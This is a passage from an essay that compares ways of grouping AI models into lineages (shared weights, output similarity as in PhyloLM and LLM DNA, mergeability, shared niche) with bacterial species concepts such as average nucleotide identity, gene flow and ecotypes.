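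The ancestry of a merge, or of a model like Naver's, is therefore best given as a list of parts or shares, each with its own source. For safety, this list is more useful than a verdict on whether the whole model is original. If Qwen's encoder misreads certain images, Naver's model may well make the same errors, but a flaw in Qwen's language model gives no particular reason to distrust Naver's. The two systems could therefore count as one lineage when assessing the first risk but not the second.

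## The view that resemblance makes a lineage

Tests of shared weights require access to the weights, which the developers of the strongest models mostly keep private. Another approach is to group models by how alike they are now, regardless of where they came from. On this view, two models belong to the same lineage if they respond to the same prompts in much the same way, even if they share no weights. A fine-tune that behaves quite differently from its base would belong to a separate lineage.

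The case for this view is mostly practical. Anyone who can send prompts to models can measure how alike they are, without historical records. *PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) compared 111 open models with 45 closed ones, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, without access to the closed models' weights.

Likeness is also closer to what users and regulators care about. Someone who asks a second chatbot to check the first gains little if both give the same answer, whatever their ancestry. A regulator who finds a dangerous response in one model wants to know which others would respond similarly. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) suggest in *LLM DNA* that auditors who find an unsafe model should start with the models grouped with it, instead of testing every new release from scratch.

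### Average nucleotide identity

Bacteriologists already sort strains by likeness, though they compare DNA instead of behaviour. The usual measure is average nucleotide identity. Software cuts one genome into $n$ short fragments and looks for the best match to each in the other genome. *L. reuteri* researchers, for example, used fragments of 1,000 DNA letters in *Genomic diversity and functional adaptation of Limosilactobacillus reuteri*. Some fragments have no counterpart, so the software sets them aside. If $M$ is the set of fragments that do match, and $s_i$ is the share of identical letters in fragment $i$, then

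$$\text{ANI} = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M} s_i, \qquad \text{alignment fraction} = \frac{|M|}{n}.$$

Average nucleotide identity measures only the parts of a genome that have a match in the other, so two strains can score highly even if one has acquired many genes that the other lacks. If 3,200 of a genome's 4,000 fragments have a match, and the matches are 97% identical on average, the average nucleotide identity is 97%. The unmatched fifth lowers only the alignment fraction, which is 80%. Varghese, Mukherjee and colleagues (2015), in *Microbial species delineation using whole genome sequences*, therefore recommend using both numbers. When they grouped 13,151 genomes this way, they found problems with nearly 18% of the named species.

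The 95% species line comes from an older laboratory technique, DNA–DNA hybridization, which measures how readily strands of DNA from two strains pair up. *Sequence‐discrete species for prokaryotes and other microbes* traces the standard to work in the 1980s and 1990s, mostly on one family of bacteria, the Enterobacteriaceae. Strains that scored above 70% with each other tended to share traits that distinguished them from relatives that scored lower, and taxonomists adopted 70% as the standard for naming species. When genome sequencing replaced hybridization, researchers found that the equivalent score on the new measure was about 95%. An estimate reported in *Microbial genomic taxonomy* puts it at 94%, and Wright and Baum used 96.5% for their own species. Because the 95% line was chosen to match an earlier convention, its origin gives no reason to expect a natural boundary there.

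### Whether bacteria fall into clusters

Jain, Rodriguez-R and colleagues (2018) nevertheless reported such a boundary in *High throughput ANI analysis of 90K prokaryotic genomes reveals clear species boundaries*. They made about 8 billion comparisons among roughly 90,000 genomes. Most pairs were either more than 95% identical or less than 83% identical, with very few in between.

A gap like this would solve a basic problem with sorting by likeness, which is that two strains can both closely resemble a third without resembling each other as closely. Strains A and C may each match B at 96% but match each other at only 93%. A 95% rule then puts B in the same species as both A and C, but puts A and C in different species. If no pair scores between 83% and 95%, this cannot happen, and any line drawn within the gap gives the same groups.

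*Re-evaluating the evidence for a universal genetic boundary among microbial species* (Murray, Gao and Wu, 2021) argues that the gap comes from biased sampling. Researchers sequence the bacteria that interest them, so databases hold many near-identical strains of a few species and hardly anything from other groups. Intermediate strains may exist in nature but be missing from the data. The *Reply to* that paper (Rodriguez-R, Jain and colleagues, 2021) describes the test behind the objection, in which the gap disappears if one keeps only a single genome from each species, or the two most different ones. But this test removes most or all of the closely matching pairs, so it would weaken the upper cluster even if the clusters were real. It shows that the pattern depends on how many genomes each species contributes, but not that intermediate strains are common.

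Sampling bacteria without choosing them first is a better test. Olm, Crits-Christoph and colleagues (2020) had already done this in *Consistent Metagenome-Derived Metrics Verify and Delineate Bacterial Species Boundaries*. They used genomes assembled from all the DNA in a sample, without growing bacteria in a laboratory. One set had 2,178 genomes from the stools of premature infants, another had 1,166 from the ocean, and a third had 1,859 from the soil of a meadow. For a fourth set, they drew ten genomes at random from each of 480 species in a reference database. All four sets had a gap near 95%, and it was clearer in the environmental samples than in the database. If biased sampling were the main cause of the gap, one would expect it to be clearer in the database.

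The gap is not universal. *Revised taxonomic classification of the Stenotrophomonas genomes* compared 1,841 genomes from one group of bacteria with the reference genomes of their named species. Of these, 600 scored between 90% and 95%, a range that should be almost empty, though some may have the wrong name. Bacterial genomes tend to form clusters with an edge near 95%, but the edge is blurred in some groups. Olm and colleagues also found that signs of gene exchange fade near the same line, which may help explain the clusters.

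### Treating prompts as genes

Yax and colleagues adapted a measure that geneticists use to compare populations. A gene can have several variants, called alleles, and populations carry them in different proportions. PhyloLM treats a model as a population, a prompt as a gene, and the prompt's possible continuations as alleles. A model that continues a prompt in one way 75% of the time is like a population in which 75% of the individuals carry one allele.

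The prompts are fragments of mathematical text or computer code, each cut off between its 20th and 100th character. They must allow different continuations. Every model would complete "May the force be with" the same way, so that prompt would not help distinguish them. The researchers sample each model's continuation of each prompt many times and keep only the first four characters. Models divide text into tokens differently, so without this rule the same word could count as two different answers.

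Let $P_1(a \mid g)$ be the share of the first model's samples that give continuation $a$ to prompt $g$, and $P_2(a \mid g)$ the same for the second model. The similarity between them is

$$S = \frac{\sum_g \sum_a P_1(a \mid g)\,P_2(a \mid g)}{\sqrt{\sum_g \sum_a P_1(a \mid g)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_g \sum_a P_2(a \mid g)^2}},$$

and the distance is $D = -\log S$. The similarity is 1 when the proportions are identical and 0 when the models never give the same continuation.

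Suppose two models each continue the prompts "The area of the triangle is" and "We can now" four times per prompt. The table shows how often each continuation occurs.

| | "half" (prompt 1) | "equa" (prompt 1) | "show" (prompt 2) | "solv" (prompt 2) | "find" (prompt 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Model B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

For the first prompt, the products add up to $0.75 \times 0.5 + 0.25 \times 0.5 = 0.5$. For the second, only "show" occurs in both models, and it contributes $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. The top of the fraction is therefore 0.75. The squares add up to 1.125 for model A and 1 for model B, so

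$$S = \frac{0.75}{\sqrt{1.125 \times 1}} \approx 0.707, \qquad D = -\log 0.707 \approx 0.347.$$

With only four samples, chance has a large effect on these numbers. Yax and colleagues settled on 128 prompts and 32 samples of each, or 4,096 short queries per model. This takes about a tenth as much text as a standard multiple-choice exam for language models.

The last step turns the table of distances into a tree by neighbour joining, a method biologists also use. It starts with every model on a separate branch from one central point. It then joins the two models whose pairing would shorten the tree most, treats the new junction as a single model, and repeats. For five models descended from Mistral 7B, the mathematical prompts produced the tree that the developers had documented. The coding prompts gave the right branches but put the root in the wrong place.

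Neighbour joining will draw a tree from almost any table of distances, including one for models with no common ancestor. It also puts every model at the tip of a branch, though some may be ancestors of others. Closed models are also harder to compare, because most chat services add hidden text to the user's prompt. Yax and colleagues judged that only 14 of their 45 closed models would continue a prompt exactly as written. They drew one tree for those 14 and all the open models, and another for the remaining closed models, because the two groups are not comparable.

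### Comparing whole answers

Wu and colleagues compare models by the meaning of their whole answers, in a method they call LLM DNA. They give each model 600 questions, 100 from each of six public datasets. A separate model converts each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar lists even if one uses "holiday" and the other "vacation". They join a model's 600 lists end to end and compress the result to 128 numbers by multiplying it by a fixed random matrix. The distance between two models is the straight-line distance between their lists of 128 numbers.

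They also define what such a summary should preserve. Let $d_H(f_1, f_2)$ be the difference between two models' outputs, averaged over all possible prompts, and let $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ be the models' summaries. The summaries qualify as DNA if there are constants $c_2 > c_1 > 0$ such that, for every pair of models,

$$c_1\, d_H(f_1, f_2) \;\le\; \lVert \tau_1 - \tau_2 \rVert \;\le\; c_2\, d_H(f_1, f_2).$$

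Two models must therefore have similar summaries if and only if they behave alike. Wu and colleagues prove that short summaries like this exist for any finite set of models, and that their length needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of models.

The name is misleading in one respect, because these 128 numbers only describe a model's behaviour, while a bacterium's DNA helps to cause its traits. Under the paper's "inheritance" theorem, a child's summary is close to its parent's if the two behave alike, which follows directly from the definition. Only experiments can show whether fine-tuning leaves behaviour much the same. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 3 model on mathematics problems and found that ten examples moved its summary by 0.69, while 10,000 moved it by 0.80. Some of the initial jump may be noise, because models choose their words partly at random, so even an unchanged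 model would answer differently the second time.

LLM DNA recognises relatives much better than PhyloLM. Wu and colleagues took 83 pairs that Hugging Face lists as related and 83 random pairs, trained a classifier on four fifths of them, and tested it on the rest. It was 92% to 93% accurate, depending on which model converted the answers into numbers. A similar classifier using PhyloLM's distances was 74% accurate, and a rule that treats all models from one organisation as related was 59% accurate. Strings of random words worked at least as well as real questions, with 95% accuracy.

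The method also helped fill gaps in the records. The developers of Orca 2 and Vicuna say they fine-tuned these models from Llama, but don't say which version. When models are grouped by their answers, Vicuna falls among the base Llama models and Orca 2 among the versions trained for chat.

In some of its apparent errors, the classifier repeatedly matched models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series with models from Qwen3, which Hugging Face does not list as related. Wu and colleagues count these matches as undocumented relationships. But Ritch measured a weight distance of 1.561 between two small models from these series, close to the maximum of 1.571. Heavy retraining can also produce such a distance, so the figure neither rules out shared weights nor gives good evidence of them. The classifier may have detected resemblance rather than descent, between models that Alibaba trained separately.

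### Models from the same laboratory

Ritch tested this possibility on a larger scale by measuring the weight distance, which compares what the models' layers do, and PhyloLM's output distance. The table's last column shows the median output distance converted back into PhyloLM's similarity score, which runs from 0 to 1.

| Relationship | Median weight distance | Median output distance | Output similarity |
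|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune and its base | 0.141 | 0.249 | 0.78 |
| Continued pretraining, and the model it started from | 1.441 | 0.430 | 0.65 |
| Pruning followed by distillation, and the original | 1.565 | 0.441 | 0.64 |
| Model pruned to a smaller width, and its original | 1.056 | 2.843 | 0.06 |
| Separately trained, same laboratory | 1.568 | 0.779 | 0.46 |
| Separately trained, different laboratories | 1.568 | 1.159 | 0.31 |

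Separately trained models from the same laboratory are clearly closer in their outputs than models from different laboratories, but their weights are just as far apart. The 95% confidence intervals for the median output distance do not overlap: 0.651 to 0.915 for models from the same laboratory and 1.003 to 1.300 for models from different ones.

However, these pairs come from the set of 117 models, 87 of which belong to the Qwen series, counting other developers' fine-tunes. The other 30 models can form only 435 pairs among themselves, so at least 88% of the 3,807 same-laboratory pairs must consist of two Qwen models. The result is good evidence that Qwen models resemble one another more than they resemble other models, but weaker evidence about laboratories in general.

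Shared training data is one likely cause of resemblance. Yax and colleagues found that the OPT, Pythia and Falcon-RW models sit close together in their tree, although three different organisations made them. Each had trained on its own version of Common Crawl, a collection of web pages. A laboratory probably reuses even more of its data from one generation to the next, along with its methods for turning a raw model into an assistant. Nobody can separate these influences using finished models alone. Researchers would have to train models that differ only in their data, or only in their methods, and compare their outputs.

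Similar ability could also make models look related. Yax and colleagues used output distances to predict models' scores on six standard tests. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.68 with the true scores, even though each was fitted without the model's own family. Output distance therefore reflects skill as well as origin, and two unrelated models that are equally good at mathematics may continue a mathematical text similarly. Biologists call resemblance that arises independently, as in the wings of birds and bats, convergence.

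Convergence is much less of a problem for average nucleotide identity. Two unrelated bacteria may come to live in the same way, but they will hardly ever evolve the same DNA sequence across most of their genomes, so high identity is strong evidence of common ancestry. The closest counterpart in AI is a comparison of weights, while PhyloLM and LLM DNA compare something more like an animal's appearance. Ritch recommends using both kinds of comparison, as biologists study both genes and traits.

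Whether the likeness between separately trained Qwen models should count as kinship depends on the purpose of the classification. Whether one model started from another's weights matters for licences and accusations of copying, but the likeness is not evidence of that. For predicting how a model will behave, however, a resemblance from shared data is as useful as one from shared weights, provided it extends to the behaviour in question. Someone relying on one AI to check another would be reckless to ignore a likeness just because the models started from different random weights.

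How alike two models seem depends on the questions they are asked. When Wu and colleagues computed the distances between models from two separate sets of prompts, the correlation was 0.78, so one set of distances accounts for about 61% of the variation in the other. Both sets consisted of ordinary test questions, and the agreement with prompts about deception or obedience could be lower. Two models may continue a proof in similar ways but differ in whether they would help a user commit a crime. Whether models fail together matters most for safety, and error correlation measures that more directly than these distances do.

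Developers can also deliberately change how closely one model resembles another. Wu and colleagues warn that someone who knew the prompts could train a copied model to answer them differently while changing little else about it. They suggest keeping the prompts secret or replacing them regularly.

### Whether models have a natural gap

If model distances had a gap like the one in bacteria, likeness would at least give an unambiguous set of groups. Weight distances come fairly close to having one. Of 15,400 pairs of models in another of Ritch's comparisons, 92% had a distance of 1.5 or more, while a typical fine-tune stays very close to its base. But this separation exists because developers usually either adjust a model lightly or train a new one from the beginning. A developer who continues training for long enough can produce any distance in between, as Pythia's checkpoints show.

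Output distances for related and unrelated pairs overlap much more than weight distances do, so no cut-off separates the two groups cleanly. Among Ritch's 117 models, a random parent–child pair was closer in its outputs than a random pair with no documented relationship 86% of the time, compared with 99.6% for weights. With the cut-off set so that only 1% of the unrelated pairs would pass, PhyloLM identified just 62% of the parent–child pairs.

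LLM DNA's better results do not show that there is a gap either. Its classifier learned the boundary from pairs that Hugging Face had already labelled as related, so the boundary comes from records of descent and not from likeness alone. The random pairs were also easy to tell apart, since the 305 models came from 153 organisations. When Wu and colleagues used only models that share Qwen's tokenizer, which are harder to tell apart, accuracy fell to between 83% and 87%. Their formal definition also leaves open whether there is a gap, because it counts one model as evolved from another if their behaviour differs by less than a threshold $\delta_H$, which can be any positive number.

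Biased sampling could create misleading clusters of AI models, as it could with bacteria. Public repositories contain many slightly modified versions of a few popular models, which would produce a cluster of very similar pairs even if intermediate models were easy to make. Olm and colleagues reduced this bias by taking whatever bacteria were present in a sample of soil or seawater. An AI researcher could perhaps sample models in proportion to their use, but many widely used models are closed, and their owners do not publish usage figures.

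Any cut-off for models is therefore a choice, and a small change can have large effects. On Ritch's figures, a cut-off of 0.5 in output distance would put a typical fine-tune in its base model's lineage but keep two typical, separately trained Qwen models apart. Raising it to 1.0 would join those two models, and raising it to 1.2 would also join more than half the pairs from different laboratories. A licensing dispute calls for a low cut-off, because a false match could harm an innocent developer. A higher one suits someone choosing a second model to check the first, because treating two similar models as independent is more dangerous in that case.

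## The view that the ability to recombine makes a lineage

Sorting by similarity requires choosing a cut-off. Mayr's biological species concept, which defines a species as an interbreeding group, seems to avoid this because it depends on whether populations exchange genes, not on how similar they are. Merging is the closest equivalent to interbreeding among AI models. On this view, two models belong to the same lineage if a developer can merge them into a model that is about as good as the originals. Their ancestry and behaviour matter only if they affect whether the merge works.

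According to Cohan Lab's *What are species?* (2015), Mayr defined species by interbreeding because he believed that gene exchange holds a population together. A useful mutation in one part of the population can spread to the rest, and constant mixing reduces the differences between the parts. When exchange stops, nothing prevents the parts from diverging permanently. If Mayr was right, interbreeding makes a species a unit as well as being a way to recognise one, which gives his definition a justification that a 95% line lacks.

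### Gene flow among bacteria

Bacteria do not mate, but homologous recombination could have the same effect if it is common enough. Diop, Torrance and colleagues (2022), in *Gene flow and introgression are pervasive forces*, tested for recombination in 227 species, each with at least 15 sequenced genomes. They counted DNA letters that do not fit a single family tree. If most of the genome groups strain 1 with strain 2 and strain 3 with strain 4, but strains 1 and 3 share an unusual letter at one position, then either the same mutation happened twice or recombination carried the letter between them.

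Simulations of each species without recombination estimated how often repeated mutation alone would produce this pattern. Only 9.7% of the real species looked like their simulated versions. A second test relies on recombination breaking up combinations of letters, especially those far apart on the chromosome. By that test, 5.7% of the species were clonal. Only 2.6% were clonal by both tests. The sample leaves out some bacteria known to be clonal, such as *Buchnera*, which lives inside insects, so the true share may be somewhat higher. Even so, purely clonal species seem to be rare.

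Diop and colleagues then looked for exchange between these species and more than 2,400 related ones. About 11% of the relatives exchanged genes so freely with another named species that the two should count as one. In general, gene flow broke off somewhere between 90% and 98% identity. Their explanation is that recombination can start only where two pieces of DNA match exactly over a short stretch, about 40 letters on average. If two genomes are identical at a share $p$ of their positions, and the differences are scattered at random, the chance that a given stretch matches exactly is

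$$p^{40}.$$

The chance of a long enough match is 45% at 98% identity, 13% at 95% and 1.5% at 90%. Gene exchange therefore declines over the same range in which taxonomists drew their line, but there is no sharp cutoff. The genetic distance at which exchange stops also depends on how long a match the species needs.

By Mayr's standard, the usual cutoff gives the wrong answer for *Salmonella*. *Gene flow and species boundaries of the genus Salmonella* (Cobo-Simón, Hart and Ochman, 2023) examined 1,142 genomes. Two subspecies of *S. enterica*, called *enterica* and *diarizonae*, are about 95% identical, so the usual rule would put them in one species. But each showed plenty of recombination among its own strains and none with any other subspecies, which makes them two species. The paper contrasts them with *Streptococcus mitis*, in which strains that are only 70% identical still form a single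 recombining species. This is hard to reconcile with the 40-letter explanation unless the differences are concentrated in certain parts of the genome, since the chance of 40 letters in a row matching would otherwise be $0.7^{40}$, less than one in a million.

Gene flow does not always give a single count of species either. Cobo-Simón and colleagues' main method uses only the genes that all the strains share, but they also ran a program that traces recent transfers across whole genomes. The program split *enterica* into six groups and did the same to another subspecies, *salamae*. Anyone counting species by gene flow must still decide which genes to include and how recent the exchange has to be.

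Exchange can also continue at a low level between species that are clearly separate. *Introgression impacts the evolution of bacteria, but species borders are rarely fuzzy* reports that an average of 2% of core genes had crossed a species border in 50 major groups of bacteria. Much higher levels are unusual but do occur. *Campylobacter coli* and *C. jejuni*, two common causes of food poisoning, are only about 85% identical, yet up to 28% of the genome in one group of *C. coli* strains came from *C. jejuni*, according to *Epistasis, core-genome disharmony, and adaptation in recombining bacteria*.

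Few strains lie on even the blurred border between *Neisseria meningitidis* and *N. lactamica*. In the original seven-gene comparison, *Fuzzy species among recombinogenic bacteria*, Hanage, Fraser and Spratt (2005) found only seven intermediate types among 667. One objection is that such mosaics come from contaminated cultures. Hanage replies that contamination would produce them at random, but they are concentrated in particular groups of strains, which seem to take up foreign DNA more readily.

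The gonococcus is harder to explain. Hanage thinks it stayed distinct because it lives apart from its relatives. But Diop and colleagues detected gonococcal sequences in 32% of the core genome of *N. meningitidis*, counting all its strains together. Some of these may be variants that both species kept from their common ancestor. If most are real transfers, living apart has isolated the gonococcus less than it seemed.

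### Whether exchange holds a population together

*Modelling bacterial speciation* (Hanage, Spratt and colleagues, 2006) tested Mayr's idea in a simulation of a million bacteria, each described by its variants of 140 genes. Every generation was a random sample of the last, so no strain had an advantage. When recombination was absent, or only as common as mutation, the population broke up into distinct clusters. When it was ten times as common as mutation, small clusters kept forming, but recombination with the other strains drew them back into the rest of the population. *Recombination and the Nature of Bacterial Speciation* (Fraser, Hanage and Spratt, 2007) distinguishes clonal divergence, in which groups separate because nothing holds them together, from sexual speciation, in which they separate only if something reduces the genetic exchange between them.

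A version of the 2006 simulation made recombination rarer between strains that differed more. Lasting clusters then formed even where recombination was frequent, but only because the decline was far steeper than in real bacteria. The rate fell by a factor of about 2.7 for every ten genes that differed, so two strains that differed in 46 of the 140 genes would recombine at a hundredth of the full rate. Each gene was about 500 letters long, and a single changed letter makes two copies count as different. Such strains would still match at about 99.9% of their letters, and in laboratory measurements a difference that small hardly affects recombination. Something else, such as a move to a new niche, probably has to separate two populations before the decline in recombination can make the separation permanent. If the original barrier disappears too soon, Hanage expects the two clusters to merge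 again.

Other biologists doubt that gene exchange is so powerful. Cohan Lab's *Recombination Does Not Hinder Prokaryotic Speciation* (2015) draws on an argument by the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane. If foreign genes enter a share $m$ of cells each generation, and natural selection removes a share $s$ of the cells that carry them, the genes settle at a frequency of about $m/s$. With $m$ at one in 100,000 and $s$ at 1%, only 0.1% of cells would carry them. Two populations could then stay adapted to different conditions while exchanging genes.

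Dillon, Thakur and colleagues (2019), in *Recombination of ecologically and evolutionarily significant loci maintains genetic cohesion*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about the plant pathogen *Pseudomonas syringae*. Its main groups seldom exchange genes, but a disproportionate number of the genes they do exchange are involved in causing disease. Dillon and colleagues think this is enough to make the groups one species. The two positions are compatible if what matters is which genes move. Selection will remove a gene that is useful only in its old surroundings, while a gene that helps everywhere will spread even if it seldom crosses between groups.

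### Why merging usually needs a shared base

To apply this view to AI models, we need to say what merging without loss means. Let $E(\theta)$ be the share of test questions that a model with weights $\theta$ gets wrong. The barrier between models A and B is the error rate of their average, minus the average of their error rates:

$$B = E\!\left(\frac{\theta_A+\theta_B}{2}\right) - \frac{E(\theta_A)+E(\theta_B)}{2}.$$

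If the barrier is zero or less, nothing was lost.

Models that started from different random weights often have a barrier between them, even when they do the same job equally well, because their internal units are numbered differently. In a tiny network with one input $x$ and two units, for example, each unit multiplies the input by an incoming weight, replaces a negative result with zero, and multiplies the result by an outgoing weight. In network A, both of unit 1's weights are 1 and both of unit 2's are −1. The first unit passes on positive inputs and the second passes on negative ones, so the output always equals the input. Network B is identical except that the two units have swapped places. Averaging A and B makes every weight zero, so the merged network outputs zero for any input. Swapping B's units back before averaging produces a merged network identical to A.

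Alignment software for large networks searches for the renumbering of one network's units that best matches them to the other's, and may also rescale their weights. Fine-tunes of one base rarely need alignment because they inherited the same numbering, so Crisostomi treats them separately from networks without a shared base. With more than two networks, matching A's units to B's and then B's to C's may not give the same result as matching A's to C's directly. Crisostomi's algorithm avoids this inconsistency by fitting all the networks to one shared numbering.

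Alignment makes this view disagree with the one based on ancestry. Two networks that started from separate random weights share no ancestor, but they belong to one lineage under this view if software can align and merge them without loss. The answer also depends on the software. Gilestro notes that methods that account for more kinds of symmetry remove more of the barrier, so a pair that nobody can merge today may become compatible without either model changing.

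### What stops two models from merging

Gilestro used alignment to distinguish barriers caused by numbering from those with a deeper cause. Two small image classifiers, trained on the same task from different random weights, had a barrier of 0.04, which alignment cut to 0.001. Two others learned conflicting labels for some of the same images. Their barrier was 0.502, and alignment reduced it only to 0.497. The merged network's accuracy fell from 0.97 to 0.03 as the share of conflicting classes rose.

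Some of this damage is unavoidable. If one parent labels a picture a cat and the other labels it a dog, no single model can agree with both. But a merged model can do worse than either parent, as Gilestro's language models did. The two parents were specialists that had learned opposite conventions for ambiguous requests, such as sorting a list without being told the direction. When their conventions conflicted on all the shared requests, each parent scored between 0.23 and 0.25 on those requests, while the merged models scored 0.02, 0.12 and 0.16 in three runs.

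Training models separately on tasks that did not conflict caused no such trouble. Gilestro trained pairs of image classifiers on different classes for up to 6.4 times as long as their original training. Each forgot the other's classes and scored about 0.50 alone, but the model made by averaging the two scored 0.955 however long they had trained apart. Language models also merged better after twelve passes through their separate tasks than after one, with accuracy on those tasks rising from 0.76 to 0.95. Other researchers have reported that longer specialist training harms merging, and that models far from their shared base keep a barrier even after alignment. Gilestro's result may therefore hold only for certain kinds of training.

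In Gilestro's experiments, a few conflicting habits did more harm than many differences that didn't conflict. In this respect the models resemble animals more than bacteria. Hart (2025), in *Genomic divergence across the tree of life*, points out that recombination between bacteria depends directly on how much their DNA differs overall, whereas changes in very few genes can stop two sexual species from interbreeding.

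If conflict between the parents causes bad merges, comparing the parents' answers beforehand should help predict them. Gilestro tested this on 39 pairs of specialists, separately varying how much the parents' conventions conflicted, how much training data they shared without conflict, and how long they had trained apart. The damage was the gap between the merged model's accuracy and the accuracy the pair would have if each task went to the parent trained on it. Damage tended to be greater when the parents gave different answers more often before the merge (rank correlation 0.45), but it had no detectable connection with the similarity of their weight changes.

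A correlation of 0.45 leaves most of the variation unexplained, and 39 pairs were too few to show that disagreement is a reliably better predictor than weight similarity. An earlier version of the test left out pairs that shared data but did not conflict. In that version, weight similarity seemed to be the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.60. Adding those pairs cut that correlation to 0.03. Similarity had apparently been a sign of shared training data, which usually came with conflict in the first set of pairs.

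The same problem could affect studies of public models, whose shared data nobody controls. Hu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Model Kinship for Merging Large Language Models*, measured how similarly training had changed the weights of models descended from Mistral-7B. The less alike the changes were, the further a merged model's performance tended to fall above or below its parents' average, with absolute correlations between 0.59 and 0.67. Similarity was worse at predicting whether a merge would help or harm. This suggests that weight distance gives some indication of how risky a merge is, which does not contradict Gilestro, who measured only damage.

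### Merging in every generation

Exchange can hold a lineage together as Mayr supposed only if it works repeatedly. In Gilestro's six-generation experiment, lineages that had to merge with a contemporary every generation kept pace with those that never merged for three generations. Their accuracy then fell from 0.65 to 0.27. Lineages that could reject a merge finished at 0.79, level with those that never merged. They rejected 44% of the proposed merges at first and all of them by the end. A simple rule of merging for three generations and then stopping worked equally well.

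Conflicting conventions, the obvious explanation, cannot alone account for the collapse under forced merging. Two of the six skills involved choosing between two options, but one required the answer "yes" or "no" and the other "1" or "2". Gilestro taught this pair in the first two generations of one population and the last two of another. Forced merging ended badly in both, at 0.28 and 0.39, and the second population collapsed before it was taught the conflicting pair. Something else must accumulate over the generations. It could be the age of the adapters that held the skills or the number of skills in each, which increased together in every version of the experiment.

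These results make it awkward to define lineages by compatibility. The three lineages shared a base model and ended up with the same six skills. But if their last refused merges would have lowered accuracy, as the forced ones did, then by that definition they had become separate lineages in six generations.

### Deciding what counts as a loss

Whether a merge counts as lossless depends on what it is compared with. Gilestro merged three specialists built on a 7-billion-weight base model. On easy tasks the best merge scored 0.87 overall, against 0.81 for the best specialist, so nothing was lost by any ordinary standard. On harder tasks the averaged model and the best specialist both scored 0.41, while keeping the specialists separate and sending each question to the one trained for it scored 0.50. The merge of the hard-task specialists therefore matched the best parent but lost some of what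 the parents could do together.

Compatibility also need not be transitive. For example, model A might have learned to answer questions with two possible answers using "yes" or "no", and model C using "1" or "2", while model B has never seen such questions. B may merge well with both A and C, although A and C cannot merge with each other. Similarly, in ring species, neighbouring populations interbreed around an obstacle such as a mountain range, except where the two ends meet.

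Hu and colleagues merged three fine-tunes of Mistral-7B in pairs and compared each merge with the average score of its parents. Merging Open-chat with one of the other two models gained 1.84 points, and merging it with the other lost 0.03. Merging those two with each other lost 0.6. If we tolerate a loss of half a point, Open-chat shares a lineage with both models, but they do not share one with each other. Differences this small may be noise, but any threshold will leave some pairs close to it. A shared base makes merging easier but does not guarantee that it will work. In a later round, one merge fell 3.96 points below its parents' average, even though all the models descended from Mistral-7B.

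Gilestro's experiments don't show how compatible separately trained large models are. The image classifiers had only about 670,000 weights each. In the language-model tests, the specialists were small adapters on a single frozen base, so nearly all their weights were identical. Gilestro repeated some of the tests on a second base from another laboratory, but did not merge models across the two bases. The experiments are therefore good evidence that conflicting habits can spoil a merge between closely related models. They provide little evidence about merging, for example, a Llama model with a Qwen model, where the architectures may not even match.

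### Potential and actual exchange

For the strongest models, the main obstacle to merging is secrecy. Outsiders cannot merge one of OpenAI's models with one of Anthropic's, because neither company publishes the weights. They also don't know whether the architectures would allow it. The gonococcus is in a comparable position if Hanage is right that it lacks opportunities to recombine rather than the ability. Calling two closed models separate lineages for this reason would make their status depend on company policy, and a leak could make them one lineage without changing the weights of either.

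In 1942 Mayr defined species as groups of populations that "actually or potentially" interbreed, but his later version, quoted in Macmillan's *What, if anything, is a bacterial species?*, mentions only interbreeding. Cobo-Simón and colleagues define bacterial species by the capacity for exchange, but their method detects exchange that has already happened, so it can miss bacteria that are able to recombine but haven't met. *Population Ecology of Glacier Bacteria from the View of Gene Flow* found recent gene flow in 55 of 95 strains of *Cryobacterium* and sorted those 55 into 18 populations. A rule that required actual exchange would either make each of the other 40 strains its own species or leave them unclassified.

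Among open-weight models, the potential to merge is easier to study because anyone can try a merge and test the result. Actual merges are harder to trace and fairly uncommon, so a rule that required them would make most fine-tunes separate lineages. A rule based on the potential to merge would group many of them with other fine-tunes of the same model.

Mayr cared about interbreeding because it holds a population together. This supports counting actual exchange, since genes that could spread but never do cannot have that effect. Similarly, two compatible models that nobody merges will keep their separate skills and flaws. Potential exchange matters more for predicting whether a varied population of AIs could become uniform, as Millidge fears. Even then, compatibility is only a rough guide, because developers can change it by realigning the units, retraining a model to drop a conflicting convention,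 or going back to an older checkpoint that still merges well. They can also pass skills between incompatible models by distillation.

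## The view that a shared niche or a common controller makes a lineage

Mayr thought that gene exchange holds a species together. The microbiologist Frederick Cohan argues that competition does this for bacteria. Bacteria with the same way of life compete for the same resources, so when one cell gains a useful mutation, its descendants can displace all the others. Cohan calls a group of bacteria that compete in this way an ecotype. Two strains belong to the same ecotype if a fitter version of one would drive out the other.

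AI models can share a fate too, because their developers often replace or withdraw many copies together, as when a company updates its chatbot for every user at once.

### How a sweep makes an ecotype

Cohan's model builds on an older idea called periodic selection, which had early support from experiments on *E. coli*. As *The dynamic genetic repertoire of microbial communities* explains, it assumes that very useful mutations are rare and that bacteria hardly ever recombine. When a cell gains such a mutation, its descendants outgrow their competitors until they make up the whole population. They all carry copies of that cell's genome, so the sweep removes variation in every gene, including genes unrelated to the advantage. Small differences then build up again until the next sweep.

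A sweep affects only the strains that share a niche. A mutation that helps a strain digest one sugar does not threaten a relative that lives on another, so the relative keeps its own diversity and has its own sweeps. Each ecotype therefore stays fairly uniform while the differences between ecotypes grow. *Population Genomic Analysis of Strain Variation in Leptospirillum Group II Bacteria* describes a "Stable Ecotype Model" in which two groups separate permanently only if a mutation allows a cell to colonise a new niche, and any other new variety lasts only until the next sweep.

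The shared-niche view explains why bacteria form clusters, which a 95% identity cutoff does not. But clusters can also appear when two populations that lived apart mix, so they are not enough to confirm the explanation. A stricter test is whether an unusually large share of the fixed differences between strains alters proteins, as expected if the strains have adapted to separate niches.

Some clusters do not match niches. *Bacterial genospecies that are not ecologically coherent* studied a local population of *Rhizobium leguminosarum*, which lives in partnership with plants such as clover. The population contained at least five genetically distinct groups, all of which stay separate over wide areas. Yet strains within a single group differ in which plants they can live with, which should not happen if each niche produced one cluster.

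### When a gene spreads without its genome

The main objection to the ecotype model is that recombination can separate a useful gene from the genome where it arose. The gene then spreads through the population while other genes remain diverse. Biologists call this a gene-specific sweep, rather than a genome-wide sweep.

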